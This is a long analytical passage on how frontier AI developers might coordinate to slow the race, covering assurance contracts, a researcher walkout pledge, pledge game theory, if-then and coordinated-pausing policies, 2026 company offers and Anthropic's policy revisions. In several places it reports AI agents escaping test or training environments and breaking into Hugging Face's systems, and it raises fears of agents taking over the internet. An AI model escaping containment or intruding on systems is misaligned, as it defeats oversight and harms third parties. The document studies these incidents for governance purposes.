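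If the mayor promises that work will start only if enough people turn up, nobody risks wasting effort, but people still do better by staying at home. If the mayor instead requires everyone to take part, one person staying at home means a flood, so each person chooses between 900 and nothing. Everyone helping and nobody helping are then both equilibria. If signing up is even slightly inconvenient, for example because it means walking to the town hall, people who expect the plan to fail will stay away, which causes it to fail.

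Tabarrok's remedy is to pay people who sign if the contract fails. Suppose a project goes ahead only if everyone signs, and the organiser promises that if anyone refuses, each person who signed will get $10. Someone who expects others to refuse should sign to collect the $10, and someone who expects everyone else to sign should also sign, because the project needs their signature. Signing is the best choice whatever the others do, and if everyone sees this, they all sign and the organiser pays nothing.

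Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested a version of the idea in the laboratory. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge money towards shared projects, each worth more to the group than it cost. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly failed, usually by a wide margin. A 20% bonus on pledges made in the first half, paid only if the campaign failed, raised the success rate by more than 50%. People kept contributing in the second half, when new pledges no longer earned a bonus. This is some of the more direct evidence that early promises encourage later cooperation, though the participants were individuals rather than competing companies.

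AI developers would face a harder version of the problem, because a company that stays out of a slowdown could gain more than those that join. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment with the same incentive. Owners of an asset decided whether to sell. A project went ahead only if enough of them agreed, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. In the second half of the sessions, groups offered a refund bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one.

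A government or foundation could offer AI developers such a bonus, but it would have to be large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The funder would also have to decide how many developers must sign. Requiring all of them prevents free riding but lets any one developer block the deal, while a lower threshold lets some stay out and pull ahead. The companies seem to prefer including everyone. According to Fortune, they want government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

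### A conditional walkout by researchers

Employees of AI companies could also make a threshold pledge, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed in May 2026. Each signatory would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests starting with a survey of what terms researchers would accept.

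The provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories would use their real names and prove where they work, but a secure website would keep their names confidential unless the threshold was met. Until then, it would publish only the number of signatures at each company, without identifying the companies.

Researchers would walk out only if every company reached N signatures, so those at one developer would not hand the lead to another by walking out alone. The outcome would therefore depend on the company with the fewest signatures. If N were 100 and three companies had 27, 98 and 125 signatures, no one would walk out.

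The larger weakness is that f in the forfeit condition may be too small to make signatories keep their promise once the threshold is met. Those who kept working would suffer some embarrassment when their names became public, but the proposal includes no other penalty. Those who stopped could lose their jobs, and foreign employees on some US visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Signatories could also revoke their pledges if their circumstances changed, so some might withdraw as the count approached N unless the organisers set a deadline for doing so.

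The proposal also faces practical obstacles. Its author knows of no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a company without alerting the employer, and expects researchers in China to face more government scrutiny and possibly consequences beyond losing their jobs. A commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

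A pledge could be useful even if it never took effect. Promising to risk one's job would be much stronger evidence of concern than signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. There is at least some support for collective action. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The author argues that if few researchers were willing to make the pledge, the case for letting the industry regulate itself would be weaker.

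### A model in which developers choose whether to pledge

If pledges are voluntary, the most reckless developers may refuse to sign. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study whether pledges can still make a race safer.

In the model, two developers race through about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. In each round, working safely costs a developer 1 and gives it a speed of 1, while working unsafely costs nothing and gives it a speed of 1.5. The two also split a market benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The faster developer wins the prize, and they share it if they are equally fast. A developer that has always worked unsafely has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The formulas give these average payoffs per round.

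| Risk of disaster, r | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 137 | 69 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 61 | 31 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 15 | 8 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 60%, the payoffs have the same order as in the original two-player game. At 10%, the developers do better if both are unsafe, because they finish sooner and the risk is small. At 90%, a developer with a safe rival does best to be safe too.

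Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs. Developers tend to copy others that earn more, rather than work out their best strategy, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random. The model then gives the share of time the population spends using each strategy.

When developers can choose only safe or unsafe strategies, the outcome depends on r and on s, the speed of unsafe work. Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when r is below about 1 − 1/s, which is 33% for s = 1.5. Unsafe behaviour spreads whenever r is below about 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% for the same s. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were safe, but most end up unsafe. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without any help.

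The full model adds a pledge to work safely, which takes effect only if both developers in a pair make it. The model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the other also pledges, otherwise unsafe |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks the pledge |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a partner that breaks the pledge |

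Punishment slows the offender, for example from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 when punishment is efficient and by 1 when it is not. In another version, an outside institution punishes offenders, and PS drops out.

Han, Santos and colleagues, in *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, summarise the results by comparing three policies.

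| Risk of disaster | No sanctions | Sanctions on all unsafe developers | Sanctions only on those that break a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Mostly unsafe | Often safe, which lowers developers' payoffs | Mostly unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Mostly unsafe | Safer | Much safer |
| Above 78% | Mostly safe | Mostly safe | Mostly safe |

Pledges help in the middle region because PS developers act safely with one another but race against anyone who refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage over them. When the risk is low, AU-out spreads instead, because developers that never pledged face no punishment. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing, and when Han and colleagues made developers ten times more or less sensitive to differences in payoff. But when punishment was inefficient, some developers that pledged and then cheated survived.

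#### Does it matter that the developers don't think ahead?

Stafford and Trager object that the framework this model builds on doesn't represent strategic choices. It assumes instead that a process like natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. This is a serious concern for frontier AI, where a handful of companies study one another closely and may run the decisive race only once. They would have no population of 100 to learn from, and no earlier races in which to discover that cheating leaves them worse off.

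One reply is that selection here stands for imitation, and companies do copy successful rivals. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) also reports that prior agreements produced more cooperation than punishment alone did in the group's more general models. But those models use the same method, so the objection applies to them too.

A better reply is that the payoffs would give strategic developers similar reasons to pledge, even without natural selection. At a risk of 60%, a developer facing a PS rival gets 51 if it makes and keeps the pledge, but only 31 if it refuses, because the rival then works unsafely too. If it pledges and cheats, efficient punishment cuts its speed to 0.5 while the punisher still moves at 0.7, so the cheat should fall behind. With inefficient punishment, the punisher stops completely and the cheat can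 win. Strategic developers might still fail to sign because each expected the other to refuse.

Stafford and Trager's other point, their assumption that a failure also harms other parties, is harder to answer. In Han's model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so the finding that sanctions on everyone go too far at low risk is based only on the developers' own payoffs. By that measure, a 30% chance of disaster is worth taking. If the disaster also hurt the public, the acceptable risk could be far lower, and developers that refused to pledge would need restraining as well.

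## What would a developer actually promise?

In the games above, "being careful" is a single move. A developer making a real pledge has to state what it will do, what triggers the promise, what ends it, who decides, and what happens if it breaks the promise. Companies have usually been clear about what they will do and vague about who decides and what happens after a breach.

Three designs for such a pledge predate 2026. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival that was close to building AGI. Under an if-then safety policy, a company promises to take precautions if its own models show dangerous abilities. Under coordinated pausing, proposed in 2023, every participating developer would pause if any one of them found such an ability.

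| | Charter clause | If-then policy | Coordinated pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | Stop competing with a rival and help it | Add safeguards, and pause if they aren't ready | Pause related work at every participating company |
| **Trigger** | A safety-conscious rival comes close to artificial general intelligence | The company's own model reaches a dangerous level of capability | Any participant's model fails a set of tests |
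| **End** | Not stated | The safeguards are in place | Participants meet safety thresholds |
| **Who decides** | OpenAI | The company | The companies, an auditor or a regulator |
| **Cost of breach** | Reputation | Reputation | Anything from bad publicity to legal penalties |

### Stop and assist

OpenAI wrote its clause because it feared that the last stage of the race would leave no time for safety precautions. Under the charter, OpenAI would negotiate the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

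A promise like this could make the leader safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a small lead takes big risks because the runner-up might otherwise overtake it. If the runner-up drops out, the leader's closest rival is further behind, so the leader has more room for caution.

The trigger is hard to apply, though. OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close to success, mostly without seeing the rival's work. A company that considers itself unusually careful may never decide that a rival qualifies. The clause also suits a race with one clear leader better than a close one. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of succeeding within two years. Both pass the suggested test, and the charter doesn't settle whether OpenAI should stop competing with a rival that might be only a month ahead.

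### If-then safety policies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an if-then policy. As Williams and Freund explain, it defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached the next level before the safeguards were ready.

For example, a model that could substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack would need much stronger protection against theft and misuse. Because a model can gain abilities between tests, Anthropic planned to test repeatedly during training and to set its warning thresholds somewhat below the dangerous level of ability.

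Under this design, a company that builds the safeguards in time never has to pause, so it has a reason to fund safety work early. The company can also make a serious promise without claiming to know when the danger will arrive.

But the promise doesn't bind rivals. The leader will usually reach a dangerous level first, so it is the most likely to have to stop while others catch up. The company also typically writes, runs and interprets the tests, even though it loses time if a model fails. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. This made it harder to change the policy quietly, but the company could still drop the promise to pause, as it later did.

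### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, extend the if-then idea to a group of developers. Their scheme has five steps.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
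4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The third step is the main addition. If a failed test stops only the company that reports it, a four-month pause means that company loses four months to each rival. If the rivals stop too, it loses no time to them, so it has less reason to hide the result or make the test easier.

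Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what would make a developer pause.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company can ignore the pressure |
| Collective agreement | It has agreed with the others to pause under certain conditions | Companies can stay out, and the agreement may break competition law |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | Everyone depends on the auditor's judgement and access |
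| Legal requirement | The law requires tests and a pause | It covers only developers within the law's reach |

Under a simple agreement, developer A can delay telling developer B that A's model has failed a test, or dispute the result. A shared auditor solves this problem because it runs the test itself and doesn't rely on A to report the result.

Every version needs a definition of "related work". If a model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, rivals might have to stop training all large models or only stop training models to write attack software, depending on the definition. A narrow definition disrupts little work but is easy to evade, while a broad one could halt work at several companies because of a fault in one company's model.

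### The offers of June and July 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house group for studying AI's effects on society, published the statement quoted earlier, in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so too. The statement didn't specify how long a pause would last or how many rivals would have to join.

Even if this had been a firm promise, it would have had the usual flaw of promises to match a rival. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the same promise, all three companies could have kept racing while each waited for the others to slow down. A pledge that took effect once all three had signed would avoid this, but the companies would still need a way to verify a slowdown, and none existed in June.

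A month later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to help create it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment on the statement's website that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many signatories wanted the option to slow down rather than an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

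### The September plan

By September, Dario Amodei no longer thought that asking for tools was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI development was speeding up because AI was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment that summer and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

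His plan has three steps.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

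Anthropic immediately made a unilateral commitment to the evaluators, whatever its rivals did, and has since begun to carry it out. This commitment makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't require Anthropic to slow down. The other steps are proposals to industry and governments.

Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, with outside confirmation, and ruled out a halt to training. He set no maximum speed for companies, but he did limit how far they should slow down, warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

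Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but that "the direction is correct".

Altman went further than the other two. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff days earlier that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

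Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific that Saturday, and Amodei and Altman made promises only about access for evaluators, so Berkowitz's description of it as a day on which "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves" is too strong. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, replied by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeals would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

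### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had taken several steps by itself.

- **A 14-day wait.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes.
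- **A later training run.** The company moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It will wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Amodei wrote in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
- **A pause in releases.** Anthropic will hold back the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.
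- **A transfer of staff.** More than 100 people are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

These steps are more specific than anything in the September plan, and some were already under way. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But the steps bind the company only loosely. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and described the measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and therefore when the wait applies.

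#### How much time do these steps buy?

Amodei recommends that the law require all frontier developers to wait much longer, 60 to 90 days at first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of both waits in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they assume that developers keep up the wait as AI takes over more of the research.

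| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Starting the training run later would matter much less. Lifland estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep working in the meantime, so the run could start with better methods.

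Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei nevertheless called the six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since a delay can set the company back against its competitors and still do little to slow AI overall. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

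Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days if AI needed six more generations to escape human control. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

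The disagreement depends partly on how rivals would respond. If they carried on, a company that stopped alone would delay the danger by a few months at most and give up its influence over what happened next. Stopping would achieve much more if it persuaded governments or other developers to act. Häggström sides with people who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. There is little evidence about how others would respond, because no leading developer has stopped for good while still competitive.

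### OpenAI's latest position

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's current position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on "evolving limits" to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

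They also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and called this a commitment that every frontier developer should be willing to make. This would be an extraordinary promise if it were clear when it applied. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal amounts to saying "there are no limits".

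That may be too harsh, because OpenAI has at least suggested a way to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the words that actually come next. Its average error, called cross-entropy loss, is

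L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

and its perplexity is e^L. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. If it improves to 1/10, its perplexity falls to 10. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, below which no developer could go without better safeguards.

Developers can calculate perplexity while a model is still training, so a limit could take effect before anyone had finished building a dangerous system. They would have to test their models on the same text and make sure no model had been trained on it. Perplexity also misses some dangerous abilities, because later stages of training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

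Another drawback of sharing the scores is that competitors get a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki judged sharing worthwhile because shared safety measures are urgent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such openness can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of restraint than its proposal. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they didn't promise to pause again if another agent escaped.

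### Commitments, expectations and requests

No offer in the table below includes a penalty for breaking it, so a company that broke its promise would risk only its reputation. It would risk even less if it had made no promise.

| Offer in 2026 | Kind | Trigger | End | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects to slow down or pause (June) | Expectation | Rivals verifiably do the same | Not stated | Anthropic |
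| Employees ask for tools to pace AI (July) | Request to government | None | Not stated | US government |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators (September) | Unilateral commitment | None, it applies at once | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Altman says OpenAI will do the same (September) | Informal commitment | None | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Amodei calls for shared limits on pace (September) | Proposal to industry and request to governments | An agreement | Not stated | Not settled |
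| Musk and Hassabis support the plan (September) | Endorsement | None | Not stated | Nobody |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in capabilities research (November) | Unilateral commitment, as an experiment | It trains a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass | Anthropic |
| OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence (November) | Proposal to other developers | A threshold that nobody has set | Developers demonstrate safeguards | Nobody named |

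### One failed test under each design

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and five months ahead of company C, and all three improve at the same speed. On 1 March, A's newest model fails a safety test by finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended computer system and breaking in without human help. Any company would need four months to build adequate safeguards, unless another company shares them.

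**The charter clause** doesn't require A to do anything, because it is about a rival's success rather than a model's danger. If B had made the same promise as OpenAI, it would have to decide whether A was close to artificial general intelligence and safety-conscious. The failed test might count as evidence that A was close, but also that A was careless. If B decided that A qualified, it would stop competing and could send engineers to help with the safeguards. Otherwise, it would keep competing.

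**An if-then policy** with a promise to pause would stop A until 1 July. If B had no such policy, it would reach A's level on 1 June and be a month ahead by the time A resumed. If B had the same policy and equally strict tests, it would have to stop from 1 June until 1 October to build its own safeguards, which would restore A's three-month lead.

Now suppose A shares its safeguards on 1 July. B can resume that day, and A loses its whole lead. An if-then policy can therefore give a leader a reason not to share its safety work.

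**Coordinated pausing** removes that reason. If A and B both stop on 1 March and resume on 1 July, A keeps its three-month lead even if it shares everything. But if C stays out, it gains four months on both of them.

| Who pauses | A compared with B afterwards | A compared with C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| A alone | 1 month behind | 1 month ahead |
| A, then B, with separate safeguards | 3 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
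| A, then B, with shared safeguards | Level | 1 month ahead |
| A and B together | 3 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| All three together | 3 months ahead | 5 months ahead |

In the voluntary version, B might decide to accept the bad publicity and keep going. Under a collective agreement, B would have promised to stop, but it would have to learn about the failed test from A. A shared auditor would tell B directly. A legal requirement could also stop C, if the law applied to it.

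All of this assumes that A admits the failure. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have reached the level its policy calls "critical". OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It deactivated and restricted access to the unreleased model involved, but did not confirm whether the models had reached the threshold. Under an if-then policy, A could likewise treat the break-in as a fault in the test environment and continue with other models.

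The 2026 offers would require much less of the three companies. If A had made Anthropic's June statement, it would expect to pause only if B and C verifiably paused too. The July statement would require nothing of anyone. Under the September commitment, A's embedded evaluators would probably see the test result and could report it, but neither A nor its rivals would have to stop.

If A had adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, the wait would have begun when training finished. If the safety test took ten days, A could use the model to help build its successor four days after the test ended, even though the model had failed. A might choose to hold the model back from customers for longer, as Anthropic is doing with its new models, but A would set the release date itself. B and C would be free to continue.

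Under OpenAI's November proposal, if the model had crossed an agreed threshold, A would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. No threshold exists yet, so A could not know whether it had to stop. If developers later set one using perplexity alone, a model could fail the break-in test while its perplexity was still within the limit.

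## Have AI developers kept their earlier promises?

AI developers have kept some of their promises, failed to keep others and rewritten the most demanding ones. A company breaches a promise if it acts against it or misses a deadline. It makes a lawful revision if it changes the promise through a procedure it had always reserved the right to use. Some promises are so vague that nobody could ever show a breach. Penalties deter only breaches, so they don't stop a company from revising a promise lawfully or make a vague promise enforceable.

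### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their capabilities and limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

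In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

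| Promise | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every danger named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

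Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, at 92%, but many earned those points only because they don't make models that generate audio or images.

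A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company could have kept the others in private. Companies may also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, but for every security indicator, at least one company published enough to earn the point.

A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment was only to "protecting children", which is vague. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, a lot given that two people guessing at random would disagree on only about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to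 ambiguous wording. If careful readers can't agree on whether a company has kept its promise, its rivals are unlikely to agree either.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

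METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published a framework by March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The 12 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had published only a draft, and Mistral, a French developer that had signed in Seoul, was not on the list. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise. These included Mistral, Meta and xAI, so publishing a framework was not enough to keep the whole promise.

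Anyone could see that missing the deadline was a breach. The promise about intolerable risk is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model exceeds it. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had broken its pledge to pause.

Releases have also caused disputes about transparency. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

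### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history of any company framework, partly because Anthropic has published its own failures. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) lists several shortfalls it found in 2024. For example, the company had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests, which could have made its models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It then rewrote the rule on timing to require tests every six months instead of every three.

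Later revisions to the policy weakened other promises. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. That same month, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that such theft had little bearing on the dangers the standard addressed. All these changes followed the policy's procedure.

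The change of February 2026 was much larger. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* notes. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

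| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main promise** | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out a list of company plans, and to promote stronger measures for the whole industry |
| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Use equally strong interim measures. If that is impossible, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
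| **Future safeguards** | Requirements tied to levels of capability | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| **Reporting** | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model is deployed | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. One is when it clearly leads the race to a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither covers a close race in which one serious rival is careless, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

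Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also reversed the default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now promises weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the strong safeguards would have stayed in place under the old policy but never take effect under the new one.

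#### Why Anthropic changed it

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high.
- **Politics.** The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly.
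- **Feasibility.** The highest level of security that it might have needed is "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could have forced Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. But this pressure is a serious flaw in any pledge where the company making it also runs the test, because harsher consequences for failing give the company a stronger motive to pass.

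Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies just behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. That alone doesn't rule out the comparison, since players in a prisoner's dilemma can also gain by taking advantage of a careful rival. The comparison would fail if those companies preferred a race to a world in which everyone took care, and in that case no conditional promise would persuade them to cooperate.

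#### What the critics said

Some critics felt Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he had never believed in the policy.

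According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new risk reports but worried about "frog-boiling". Without a fixed line, a company could accept slightly more danger each time and never reach a point where it had to stop. Williams and Freund argue that deploying a model in breach of a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but publishing a report that admits to high risk probably won't. They still came to think that the change was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic was unlikely to honour. They also note that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use.

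Judged by the policy's text alone, this revision was allowed, because Anthropic followed the policy's procedure and acted before any situation had required a pause. The critics' underlying objection is that Anthropic let people rely on a promise it was free to withdraw.

The new promises have been just as easy to revise. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share its full risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. By July, it had narrowed this to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Between those dates, it strengthened outside oversight by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews.

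### Clauses that react to rivals

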